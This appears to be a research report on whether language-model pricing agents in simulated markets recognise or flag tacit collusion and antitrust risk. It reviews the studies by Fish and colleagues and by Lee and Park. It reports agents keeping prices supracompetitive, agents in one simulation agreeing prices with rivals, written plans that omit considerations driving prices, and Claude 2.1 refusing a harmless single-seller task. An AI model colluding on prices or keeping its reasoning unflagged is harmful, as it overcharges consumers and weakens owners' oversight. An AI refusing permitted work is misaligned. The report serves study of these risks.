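# Do language-model pricing agents recognise collusion or antitrust risk in their written reasoning?

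## High prices without an agreement, and what counts as recognising collusion

A pricing agent is a program that sets a seller's prices and revises them in response to sales figures and competitors' prices. Older pricing agents follow fixed rules or learn by trial and error from numbers alone. A newer kind runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The seller describes the task in ordinary English, and the model reads recent market data and responds with written reasoning and a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

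Economists have placed language-model pricing agents in simulated markets, told them to maximise profit, and found that prices settled at supracompetitive levels. A price is supracompetitive when it exceeds what firms would charge if each made its best reply to its rivals in a single period. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), had already found that agents trained with Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, learned to keep prices high. Unlike Q-learning agents, which produce only a table of numbers, language-model agents write down plans and reasons, so a researcher can check whether they ever describe their conduct as collusion or mention the law.

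Whether a researcher finds that a pricing agent recognised collusion or antitrust risk depends on how the simulated market works, what competition law forbids, and which of the agent's writings the researcher reads. It also depends on how much the agent must write before it should count as recognising either one.

### The simulated market

Many of the experiments use the market from Calvano and colleagues, or a close variant. Two firms (a duopoly) sell similar but not identical products. In each period, both firms set their prices at the same time, customers buy one of the products or nothing, and the firms see the result before the next period begins. Fish and colleagues ran this market for 300 periods at a time, as did Lee and Park (2026), who compared nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive*.

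A formula known as logit demand decides how customers choose. Each firm's price p gives its product an attractiveness score w, which falls as the price rises:

w = e^((2 − p) / 0.25)

Firm 1 then sells

q₁ = 100 × w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1)

units, and firm 2's sales follow in the same way. The 2 in the score stands for the quality of the product and the lone 1 in the denominator for the option of buying nothing. The 100 only sets the scale. The 0.25 reflects how different the two products seem to customers: with a smaller number, a small price gap would move more of them to the cheaper seller. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

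The agents never see this formula. Fish and colleagues gave their agents the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 periods of past prices, along with the agent's own sales and profits. Lee and Park gave theirs only both firms' last prices and the agent's cumulative profit. The agents have to infer everything else from what happens when prices change.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The first is the Nash price, about 1.47, at which neither firm can earn more by changing its own price while the other firm's price stays the same. It is the competitive outcome of a single period, and each firm earns 22.29. The second is the monopoly price, about 1.92, which a single owner of both firms would choose to maximise their joint profit. Each firm earns 33.75 at that price. Customers pay more and some stop buying, so the two firms together sell about 73 units, compared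 with 94 at the Nash price.

To compare experiments, researchers place the agents' profit on a scale between these benchmarks. Lee and Park take their version from Calvano and colleagues:

collusiveness index = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

Agents score 0 if they earn the Nash profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. Prices below the Nash level give a negative score, and two firms selling at cost would score about −1.9.

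The index measures profit, which does not rise steadily with price. If both firms charged 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, each would earn 30.42 and the index would be 0.71. If both charged 2.20, far above the monopoly price, they would lose so many customers that the index would drop to 0.53. A middling score can therefore come from either moderate or excessive prices, and it is necessary to check the prices to tell which.

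The scores also depend on correct profit benchmarks. For a market of size 1, Lee and Park's appendix gives profits of 0.183 at the Nash price and 0.316 at the monopoly price. The demand formula with their stated parameters gives 0.223 and 0.337; the appendix's derivation leaves out the parameter set to 0.25. If the printed figures were used to calculate the scores, two firms at exactly the Nash price would score 0.30 instead of 0. One of their duopoly averages is also 1.04, although two identical firms cannot on average earn more than the monopoly profit. Their ranking of models is probably more reliable than the exact scores, and a small positive score is weak evidence of supracompetitive pricing.

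### Why a firm might leave a profitable price cut alone

Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price. One of them could take customers from the other by charging less, and the most profitable cut goes down to about 1.65. The demand formula gives these results for one period:

| Situation | Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's units | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
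| Firm undercuts | 1.65 | 1.925 | 63.3 | 41.15 | 19.49 |
| Both at the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.29 | 22.29 |

The cut gains the firm 7.40. If the rival responds with the Nash price in the next period and the firm has to match it, the firm earns 22.29 instead of 33.75, a loss of 11.46. Over the two periods it earns 63.44, compared with 67.50 if it had held its price. One period of retaliation therefore makes the cut unprofitable, even if both firms then return immediately to the monopoly price.

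This conclusion holds only if the firm cares about future profit and expects retaliation. If retaliation lasts one period, the firm has reason to hold its price when it values next period's profit at roughly 65 per cent or more of today's. If it expects the low prices to last forever, about 39 per cent is enough. In what economists call a reward-punishment strategy, each firm answers a low price with low prices and a high price with high ones. The prospect of a price war, a run of mutual cuts that hurts both firms, keeps prices up. Sustaining high prices this way without communicating is called tacit collusion.

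The firms in the example never communicate. Each can do the calculation alone, from its own sales records and the prices it sees. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so it may not show up in the price data. It can still appear in written plans, so Fish and colleagues searched their GPT-4 agents' notes for sentences about price wars.

Such sentences are hard to interpret, however, because a rival that was not trying to punish anyone would cut its price too. Facing a competitor at 1.65, its most profitable reply for that period is about 1.55, which raises its profit from 19.49 to roughly 30. An agent that writes "if I cut, they will cut" may be relying on a punishment that sustains a collusive price, or it may just be predicting ordinary competition. High prices can also arise without collusion. An agent that settled on 1.92 early and never tried 1.65 would look much like a colluding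 one from outside.

### Where the law draws the line

In the United States the main provision is section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A violation is a felony. The current text, reproduced in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 1*, allows fines of up to $100 million for a corporation, and fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to ten years for an individual.

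The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by associations of firms, and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Its first example is fixing purchase or selling prices. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, without settling terms. Max-EuP's *Prohibition of Restrictive Agreements and Exemptions*, an encyclopedia entry, links the prohibition to a "postulate of independent behaviour" in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, under which firms are supposed to decide for themselves how they act on the market.

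Neither provision caps prices or obliges a firm to undercut its competitors. Two firms that each see the other's posted price, do the calculation in the table and decide separately to stay at 1.92 have not entered a contract or conspiracy. Such parallel pricing is generally lawful, even if customers pay much more. The offence is explicit collusion, in which competitors fix prices by communication or agreement, so a price of 1.92 can be lawful or unlawful depending on how the firms arrived at it.

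So far, the use of pricing software has not removed the need to prove an agreement, although enforcers have been warning companies about such software. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, the US Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, Daniel Glad, discussed when the use of pricing algorithms becomes a crime. According to Mondaq's summary, also titled *Old Crime, New Code*, he said that prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that competitors agreed, as in a traditional cartel case. It is uncertain how a court would apply this to an algorithm. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* points out that no court has yet tested criminal law on pricing algorithms; a 2015 prosecution that involved one ended in a plea deal.

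Shared software is a difficult middle case, because competitors who never contact each other may all hand their pricing to the same supplier. DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), another law firm's account of the speech, takes its message to be that firms cannot do by knowingly using an algorithm what they could not do by simple agreement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already made a similar point about hotels in a March 2024 court filing, which Jain and Kiran (2025) describe in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in advice that Fish and colleagues quote, treats it as a red flag when a company adopts a tool on the understanding that its competitors use it too and that it will help stabilise prices. These cases depend on an understanding among the companies, which two sellers who happen to use the same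 language model, as in the usual experiment, do not have.

An agent that sees only prices may therefore have no offence to report, and it could be right not to mention antitrust law. But if an agent writes to its rival proposing a price of 1.92 and the rival accepts, the exchange looks like the agreement that both provisions require. Agents in a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs did agree on prices. Lawyers may still dispute whether two programs can form an agreement on behalf of companies that never intended one, but a competent human pricing manager who received such a message would know to call the legal department.

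The word "collusion" can also cause confusion, because economists often use it for an outcome. Fish and colleagues adopt a definition under which algorithmic collusion occurs whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive results that no human designed them to produce, with or without an agreement. Jain and Kiran go further. In their small test, two firms run by Google's Gemini model, with no channel between them, split two products so that each firm dominated one. They present this sort of profit-maximising coordination as textbook collusion. An economist might accept that label, but a prosecutor would want to know who had agreed to what. An agent that never uses the word may therefore be overlooking collusion in the economist's sense while getting the law right.

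### The texts that researchers read

These agents produce several kinds of writing for different readers, and a warning that would be natural in one kind may be out of place in another.

A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so Fish and colleagues gave each agent a file for plans and another for insights, which it rewrote every period and received again in the next. In trials with a single seller and no competitor, the agents reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when they kept both files, in 11 of 12 when the researchers erased only the plans, and in 6 of 12 when both files were erased. The agent writes the plans file for its own later use in choosing what price to try next, and a legal opinion would be of little help with that.

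When an agent is asked to explain its reasoning, it writes for whoever set the task. Fish and colleagues had their agents fill in a form that began with a space for "observations and thoughts", followed by plans, insights and the price. Lee and Park told their agents to reason step by step before choosing a price, and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). In both cases an agent could raise a concern where its user would see it, though neither group of researchers asked for one.

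Reasoning models also produce a trace, which is working text written before the visible answer. GPT-5.2, which Fish and colleagues used in a later rerun of their experiment, is one such model. The trace has no obvious reader, which makes it attractive to people who want to know what the agent was considering. But the companies that sell these models often hide the trace or show only a summary. The full trace may mention antitrust even when the summary does not.

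Finally, some experiments let agents send messages to their rivals. Researchers can read these messages for signs that an agent recognises collusion, but a message can also be an attempt to coordinate, as when an agent offers to hold its price if its rival does the same. The agent may also choose its words with the rival in mind, so a friendly phrase such as "healthy margins for everyone" is poor evidence of how the agent itself understands the deal. Its private notes from the same period, where they exist, are better evidence.

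Researchers do not always keep these forms apart. Fish and colleagues, for example, count everything an agent writes before its price, including plans, as its chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in words). That is reasonable for a study of why prices stay high, but for the question of recognition it matters whether the word "cartel" appears in a private note or in a warning to the user. A separate problem is the text's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what drives the agent's prices.

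### Four degrees of recognition

In studies of pricing agents, "recognising" collusion may mean that an agent mentions price wars, says that it and its rival are keeping prices high together, calls this collusion, or tells its user about it. The table separates these meanings, using invented examples from an agent that has reached the monopoly price.

| Degree | What the text contains | Invented example |
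|---|---|---|
| Strategic talk only | Prices, margins and the danger of a price war | "A cut to 1.65 could start a price war. Hold at 1.92." |
| Describing coordination | The agent's restraint as one half of a mutual arrangement | "They hold as long as I hold, and we both earn more this way." |
| Naming | The agent's own conduct labelled as collusion, a cartel, price-fixing or an antitrust risk | "In effect we are colluding at 1.92." |
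| Flagging | A warning to the user or operator, or a refusal to continue because of the problem | "Please have a lawyer look at this before I set another price." |

The scale is a working tool made for this report to compare experiments that measured different things. It is not a legal test.

Some statements are hard to classify. A sentence about price wars can imply mutual restraint, but ordinary competition also produces price cuts, so the sentence counts as strategic talk unless the agent spells out the arrangement. Naming requires the agent to apply the label to its own conduct. An agent that writes "I must avoid any collusion" and then holds the monopoly price has shown that it knows the word, and perhaps the rule, but has not connected either to its own pricing.

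An agent can reach a higher degree of recognition without showing the lower ones. In the single-seller trials of Fish and colleagues, Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, abandoned two of its three runs. In the refusal they quote, it objected that its advice might "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". This counts as flagging, although it does not mention collusion. As a sign of collusion, it was also a false alarm, since the market had no second firm to collude with. An agent that objected to every pricing task would score well but be useless, so a high score does not guarantee good judgement.

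The right degree of recognition also depends on the market. If an agent that sees only prices wrote that it was committing criminal price-fixing, it would be wrong about the law. "Tacit collusion" would be accurate, and might be useful to an owner who wants to stay well clear of an investigation. Fish and colleagues quote Glad telling companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", and an owner can hardly act on a pattern that the agent noticed but did not report. It is much harder to justify an agent writing only about margins when it has just agreed a price with a competitor by message.

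## GPT-4 pricing agents whose plans speak of price wars

The GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues tested could not message competitors, so they had no cartel agreement to report. Their instructions did not specify whether a person or a program set the other firm's prices. The agents' writing can still show whether they noticed that they and a rival were keeping prices high together.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, Fish and colleagues analysed the agents' prices but not their written reasoning. They began analysing the reasoning later that year, and the current version, from August 2026, covers both. All the text they analysed comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so findings about its writing are best treated as historical.

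### Two prompts and 42 runs

Every agent received the same basic instruction to help a user set a price, with the "TOP PRIORITY" of maximising the user's long-run profit. Fish and colleagues then added one of two endings. The profit prompt (P1) repeated the goal and included an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt (P2) encouraged "risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more units. Neither ending mentioned cooperation, retaliation or the law.

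Each prompt was tested in 21 duopolies of 300 periods each, with both firms given the same prompt. All prices and costs were multiplied by 1 in a third of the runs, by 3.2 in another third and by 10 in the rest, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers, so some plans mention prices near $2 and others near $6 or $20. Prices with a dollar sign come from the agents' own plans. All other prices below are on the original scale, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

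In the prompt, the plans file was for "what pricing strategies to test next" and the insights file was for lessons about pricing. Entries in both were supposed to be precise and succinct.

The paper's appendix includes an example from a run with slightly different instructions. In period 9 the agent wrote that it would continue to price 0.25 to 0.50 below its competitor, but in the same reply it set a price of 1.80, only 0.05 below the last price it had seen. The competitor also chose 1.80, and each firm earned 32.66, which is about 0.90 on the collusiveness index. The agent did not write in either file that the two firms were together earning almost as much as a monopolist. It had no direct way of knowing this, but it could see that both firms were charging well above its own unit cost.

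Agents charged supracompetitive prices under both prompts. Over the last 50 periods, agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.62, for an index of 0.55. Agents with the profit prompt charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. Prices also stayed above the Nash level when Fish and colleagues made demand fluctuate randomly or gave one firm a better product.

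Like the agents with the undercutting prompt, those with the profit prompt knew that pricing below a competitor typically sells more, but their instructions did not draw attention to it. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents under each prompt whether this was true, and all 20 answers under each prompt were "Yes".

The same may be true of legal knowledge. An agent may be able to define a cartel yet never mention one while choosing between prices of 1.85 and 1.90. GPT-4 could discuss the law, since ChatGPT running on it described price coordination between competitors as illegal when Fish and colleagues asked.

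### 239 sentences about price wars

The experiment had 42 runs of 300 periods, with two agents in each run, and produced 25,200 plans. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and searched for "price war" and "pricing war". They found 239 matching sentences, or about one in 370. These came from at most 239 plans, so fewer than one plan in a hundred mentioned a price war.

Most of the 239 were warnings. In period 24 of one run, an agent with the profit prompt planned to avoid cuts "that could initiate a price war, impacting overall industry profits". In an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues showed a sentence advising the agent to "avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war". One agent with the undercutting prompt planned to keep its own price around $10 and wait for the next move if its competitor started a price war by pricing below cost.

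Fish and colleagues sorted the sentences by attitude using an embedding model, which turned each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. They made one reference point from four sentences about avoiding a price war and another from four sentences about starting one, then checked which was closer to each sentence from the plans. By this measure, 221 of the 239 sentences (92 per cent) were about avoiding a price war. The method also correctly sorted all 14 sentences in a separate check, but eight of those had been used to define the reference points, so only six were new. That is a small test, but the distinction is simple and the method probably gets it right most of the time.

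The search probably missed more than the sorting did, because a plan can refer to the risk of retaliation without using either phrase. One plan from the undercutting runs, for instance, recommended caution when the competitor's price was low, "avoiding intense price competition". The count of 239 sentences is therefore a minimum for this kind of reasoning.

According to the talk by Fish and colleagues, plans that aimed to avoid a price war were 1.5 times more likely to come from the profit prompt than from the undercutting prompt. This fits the higher prices under the profit prompt. However, a third prompt they tested in spring 2025 does not fit this pattern.

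The third prompt was the undercutting prompt with a new goal, to maximise profit over many periods while recognising that profit "received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In theory, a firm that cares less about future profit should cut its price more readily. In 12 runs, Fish and colleagues found an average price of 1.685, barely below the 1.689 under the original undercutting prompt.

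The plans contained 94 sentences about price wars, 91 of which were closer to avoiding one. A randomly chosen plan was 1.7 times more likely to discuss price wars than a plan under the undercutting prompt. It was also slightly more likely to do so than a plan under the profit prompt, although that difference could be due to chance. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that played it down, made the model "think" about it more. These agents charged clearly less than the agents with the profit prompt but wrote about price wars at least as often, so how often an agent mentions price wars is a poor guide to its prices.

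On the four-degree scale of recognition, the quoted warnings are strategic talk. The one about "industry profits" comes closest to describing coordination. The agent's instructions concerned one user's profit, but the industry includes the rival, so the agent had at least considered what a price war would cost both firms. It did not write that the rival was holding back from price cuts in return, or that the two firms had any arrangement.

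### Planting a sentence in the plans file

A warning about price wars could be mere business talk with no effect on the price. In their talk, Fish and colleagues list three ways to find out what strategy an agent follows: study its prices, read its stated reasoning, or examine the inside of the model. The last was not an option for them with frontier models. They used the first two, and designed an experiment, which they call implantation, to test whether an agent that writes about avoiding a price war also acts on it. It works as follows:

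1. Take one of the 42 runs and return the simulation to the moment before one of periods 2 to 13, with the record of past prices intact.
2. Erase one agent's plans and insights.
3. Put a single sentence about avoiding price wars in the plans file.
4. Ask the agent for a price, and compare it with the price that the agent set in the same period of the original run.

Two agents in each of 42 runs, at 12 periods, give 1,008 situations. Fish and colleagues report 3,024 observations, which corresponds to three sentences in each situation. They then repeated the procedure with four sentences about undercutting, such as "Continue with aggressive undercutting when the competitor's price drops", which gave 4,032 observations. The table shows the average change in price, and its last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

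| Sentence in the plans file | All runs | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercutting the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |
| Gap between the two | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.083 |

The agents charged more after reading about price wars and less after reading about undercutting. The wording must have made a difference, because Fish and colleagues erased the old files in both versions of the experiment and prices still moved in opposite directions. Erasing the files may have shifted prices too, and the researchers acknowledge that they changed several things at once.

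The effect is small. A rise of 0.039 is about 4 per cent of the difference between the monopoly price and the unit cost (Fish and colleagues put it at approximately 5 per cent), and about 9 per cent of the difference between the Nash price and the monopoly price. It also covers only one price in the early periods, when agents were still experimenting. The effect might grow if an agent copied a plan from period to period, but the agent might also drop the plan as soon as the sales figures contradicted it.

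The experiment is good evidence that agents act on what is in the plans file. It is weaker evidence about why prices were high in the original runs, where sentences about price wars appeared in fewer than one plan in a hundred. Agents with the undercutting prompt ended up about 0.22 above the Nash price, and sentences that were so rare and moved the price by a few hundredths cannot directly account for much of that gap. Fish and colleagues conclude only that price-war concerns explain the high prices "in part", and they base even this partly on concerns the agents did not write down.

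### A disposition that the plans rarely put into words

The difference between the two prompts in the table suggests that agents have concerns about price wars that they do not write down. Sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit prompt already leads agents to have "thoughts" of avoiding price wars, which the plans typically do not spell out, so a written reminder adds little. Sentences about undercutting had a larger effect under the profit prompt, which suggests that agents with the undercutting prompt were already inclined to undercut.

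If this is right, an agent's plans can leave out a consideration that is affecting its prices. The agents with the profit prompt behaved as though they wanted to avoid a price war, but most of their plans didn't contain the phrase. Similarly, the absence of the word "collusion" from GPT-4's plans would not rule out that it was aware its conduct amounted to collusion, though nothing in the experiment indicates that it was.

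The figures could also reflect what implantation removes, since the new sentence replaces whatever the agent had written before. If agents with the profit prompt had been writing plans that kept the price up, deleting those plans would lower the price and mask part of the new sentence's effect. If agents with the undercutting prompt had been writing plans that pushed the price down, deleting them would raise it. The last row of the table is consistent with this explanation, as replacing an undercutting sentence with one about price wars made a similar difference under both prompts, 0.070 and 0.083. The prompts differ more in where the original prices stood relative to the two results. Repeating the experiment with a neutral sentence or blank files would help separate the explanations.

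On this second interpretation, the plans did express the disposition to avoid price wars, but in other words. Plans to stay within a profitable range were especially common under the profit prompt, and an agent that follows such a plan will not start a price war, whether or not it mentions one. On either interpretation, counting mentions of price wars underestimates how much the idea matters, but a closer reading of the plans could reveal the disposition only if the second is correct.

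### Did the agents punish price cuts?

Warnings about price wars make most sense if rivals really do retaliate. Fish and colleagues looked for this in the prices with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely one quantity follows others:

price now = a constant for each firm in each run + γ × own last price + δ × competitor's last price + error

A positive δ means an agent tends to charge less after its competitor charges less, and more after its competitor charges more. A positive γ means the agent's own prices persist, so a price cut lasts for several periods and gradually fades. The estimates exclude the first 100 periods, and each column below is based on 2,100 observations (standard errors in brackets).

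| | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price (γ) | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.280 (0.083) |
| Competitor's last price (δ) | 0.103 (0.046) | 0.022 (0.013) |

All four estimates are positive, and both coefficients are larger under the profit prompt, where prices were higher. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment strategy that is steeper and longer-lasting under the profit prompt. The agents that warned more often about retaliation also seemed to retaliate more.

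However, the estimated responses are too small to resemble a price war. If a competitor drops from the monopoly price to 1.65, a cut of about 0.27, the regression predicts that an agent with the profit prompt will lower its price by about 0.03 in the next period, and an agent with the undercutting prompt by less than 0.01. An ordinary competitive seller, choosing its most profitable price each time without trying to punish its competitor, would lower its price by about 0.11, more than either agent.

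This does not rule out punishment, because a regression averages over thousands of small movements and could hide a few severe responses to large cuts. But a positive δ alone could reflect either retaliation or a competitive reply, and under the undercutting prompt δ is only weakly distinguishable from zero. A more direct test would be to force one agent to make a large cut and observe how the other responds.

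Fish and colleagues came somewhat closer to this in a further experiment, which paired an agent given the profit prompt with one given the undercutting prompt in 21 runs. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a rival with the same prompt, so it did respond to tougher competition. The agent with the undercutting prompt still earned more than its rival, so if the lower price was meant as punishment, it was too mild to remove that advantage.

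The 2024 version also includes runs in which GPT-4 faced a Q-learning agent. Q-learning needs far more than 300 periods to learn, so this agent's prices were close to random, and it could neither make threats nor respond to them. GPT-4 still charged more than the Nash price, but this does not require collusion. The random prices averaged about 1.70, and the most profitable reply to a competitor's price of 1.70 is about 1.57. A price above the Nash level can therefore be a sensible response to a competitor whose prices happen to be high, and an agent responding this way would have no collusion to report in its written reasoning.

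### Looking for the law in 20 clusters

Fish and colleagues searched the plans for price wars, but they report no count for "collusion", "cartel" or "antitrust". Their closest equivalent to a general survey of what the agents wrote is a summary of all 88,419 sentences. They converted each sentence to 3,072 numbers with the same embedding model, compressed these to 20, and used a standard algorithm to group the sentences into 20 clusters of similar meaning. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, then wrote a four-word description of each cluster from the ten sentences closest to its centre.

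None of the 20 descriptions refers to collusion or the law. The table groups them by subject and includes a few words from one printed sentence in each group.

| Subject | Clusters | Words from an agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at a profitable price or below a ceiling | 1, 3, 4 | "the sweet spot for maximizing profits" |
| Watching the competitor and reacting | 5, 6, 10 | "remain responsive to changes in the competitor's pricing" |
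| Pricing just below the competitor | 11, 15, 20 | "maintaining a price slightly lower than our competitor's price" |
| Trying out other prices | 7, 8, 12, 17, 18, 19 | "Test the waters at a slightly lower price point" |
| Reviewing results | 9, 13, 14 | "Monitor outcomes to adjust pricing strategy accordingly" |
| Reducing costs | 2 | "Coordinate with the production team" |
| Avoiding large price changes | 16 | "potentially hurt industry profits" |

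The paper's supplement prints 20 sentences from each cluster, the ten closest to its centre and ten random ones, 400 in total. None of them contains the words "collusion", "cartel", "antitrust" or "price-fixing", and none refers to the law, a regulator or an agreement with the competitor. The sentences in clusters 1 to 12 are about price ranges, tests and sales. Clusters 13 and 14 contain routine promises to review the strategy, and the sentences in cluster 15 combine a target range with a small discount on the competitor's price.

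Cluster 16 contains the two sentences about "industry profits", both from the profit prompt. The other reasons in the cluster for avoiding large price changes concern the seller and its customers, such as lost margins, lower perceived value or lost trust. Clusters 17 to 20 are about tests of higher prices and different ways of undercutting. One sentence in cluster 18 contains a proposal for "non-competitive pricing", which in context means setting a price without regard to the competitor, perhaps as high as the $14.44 limit, to find out whether customers take a high price as a sign of quality. The phrase sounds like an admission if it is read without that context.

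Many of the plans would suit a competitive market just as well. An agent with the profit prompt decided in period 42 to stay between $2.00 and $2.10, which had "proved to be most profitable so far". An agent with the undercutting prompt gave almost the same reason in period 182 for staying between $4.75 and $4.95. A reader could not tell from these two statements alone that only the first agent was overcharging customers. Its range is above the monopoly price, while the second agent's range, from a run with prices multiplied by 3.2, is $1.48 to $1.55 on the original scale, close to the Nash price.

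The agents also wrote about things they could not control. Cluster 2 includes proposals to lower production costs, which were fixed, and to consult a production team, which did not exist. In other sentences, the agents planned weekly or monthly reviews, although the simulation had no weeks or months. GPT-4 seems to have drawn partly on general business habits when writing its plans. None of the printed sentences suggests consulting a lawyer, although that is a business habit too.

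The 400 sentences are a small sample, and half of them were chosen because they are typical, so a rare topic would have little chance of appearing. The other 200, chosen at random, contain no mention of a price war, although the full set has at least 239. At that frequency, a random sample of 200 would contain about 0.5 mentions on average, so finding none is unremarkable. If the 200 are treated as a simple random sample, the absence of "cartel" is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or some 1,300 sentences in the full set.

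The cluster descriptions are even less sensitive to rare topics. The smallest cluster holds 2.5 per cent of the sentences, or about 2,200, so a few dozen remarks about antitrust law would be grouped into a larger cluster, as the remarks about price wars were. The descriptions therefore show at most that GPT-4's plans did not commonly name collusion or antitrust risk.

The text analysis leaves out the "observations and thoughts" at the start of each reply and the insights file, where a warning is more likely to appear than in the plans. If an agent wrote "this looks like tacit collusion" in its observations and then planned to hold its price, none of the counts would include the remark.

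Refusals could also have gone unrecorded. When a reply did not follow the required form, the program asked again, up to ten times, and ended the run if every attempt failed. No duopoly run ended this way, so GPT-4 did not persistently refuse to set prices there. But if it refused once and complied at the next attempt, the run continued. In the single-seller trials, about 0.3 per cent of GPT-4's queries needed a retry. Fish and colleagues do not describe the failed replies, which may only have had formatting errors.

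Searching the complete replies for a few legal terms would settle most of this in minutes, but the replies do not appear to be public. Fish, the first author, links to code for several of her other papers on her web page, but as of June 2026 she lists neither code nor data for this one.

### The rerun with GPT-5.2

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the duopoly experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. They used the profit prompt for both firms, set the model to "high" reasoning effort, and again ran 21 duopolies of 300 periods. Over the last 50 periods the average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19. The collusiveness index is therefore

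(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43

The median price was 1.72 and the median profit 29.19, which would give an index of 0.60. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would each have earned about 32.5, so prices must have differed considerably between firms, runs or periods. GPT-5.2 still kept prices well above the Nash level, but it earned less from them than GPT-4, whose profits came close to the monopoly level with the same prompt. In a follow-up paper, Fish and colleagues also found that models from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series tended to set supracompetitive prices, to varying degrees.

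The paper reports only prices and profits for GPT-5.2. It gives no count of sentences about price wars, no clusters and no implantation results, so it is unknown whether the newer model's plans resemble those of GPT-4. GPT-5.2 could also have mentioned collusion or the law in its reasoning trace, which GPT-4 did not produce.

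## Nine models compared: cooperative intent stated but not flagged

Fish and colleagues analysed the writing of only one model, GPT-4. Lee and Park collected written reasoning from nine models, most of them newer, and compared it with the prices the agents then set. They conclude that an agent's written reasoning can match its behaviour and still "describe harmful behavior without flagging it", but their experiment did not test whether the agents flagged anything.

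### Nine models, two prompts and 114 runs

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are commercial models. The other six are much smaller models that anyone can download. All firms in a market used the same model. Lee and Park ran 66 markets with two firms and 48 with three, each for 300 rounds. They left Gemma 9B out of the three-firm markets for technical reasons.

Both prompts told the agent to maximise its "long-run cumulative profit" and to think about how today's price affects the future. Prompt B added that a lower price might attract customers from the competitor. Neither prompt mentioned cooperation or the law. The agents had no plans file or longer price history, so they could not see how a rival had reacted to an earlier price cut and had less chance than the GPT-4 agents to notice a mutual arrangement.

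The table shows the average collusiveness index over both prompts.

| Model | Duopoly runs | Duopoly index, as printed | Duopoly index, recalculated | Three-firm index, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 0.561 | 0.30 | 0.271 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 0.370 | 0.08 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 0.181 | −0.14 | 0.096 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10 | −0.298 | −0.69 | −0.548 |
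| Qwen-2.5 7B | 6 | −0.815 | −1.29 | −0.684 |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | −0.887 | −1.38 | not run |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 10 | −1.134 | −1.66 | −0.585 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6 | −2.196 | −2.90 | −1.573 |

The recalculated column corrects for the faulty duopoly benchmarks in the paper's appendix. The round-by-round results suggest that Lee and Park did use them for their scores. The highest score in any duopoly round is 1.161 instead of 1, which is almost exactly what two firms at the monopoly price would get with the printed figures. The conversion is:

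recalculated index = 1.161 × printed index − 0.348

The ranking of the models stays the same after recalculation, but some conclusions change. Mistral 7B's profits are above the Nash level according to its printed score of 0.181, but slightly below it according to the recalculated score. GPT-5's median per-round score with Prompt B falls from 0.356 to 0.07, so in about half of those rounds it earned at most slightly more than the Nash profit.

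Lee and Park also report that collusion weakened in all three commercial models when a third firm joined the market. Their three-firm benchmarks are nearly right, so those scores need little correction. But only Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a clear drop from its recalculated duopoly score. GPT-5 hardly changes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores higher with three firms than with two.

There are too few runs to say much about such differences. In duopolies, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.720 with Prompt A and 0.021 with Prompt B, from three runs each. In three-firm markets with Prompt A, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.406 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the true average could be zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's high duopoly profits are the firmest result because they appeared under both prompts and in nearly every round.

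### Comparing stated causes with estimated causes

Lee and Park tested faithfulness in two ways. One of them compares what an agent wrote about cause and effect with patterns in the market data. For duopolies it works as follows:

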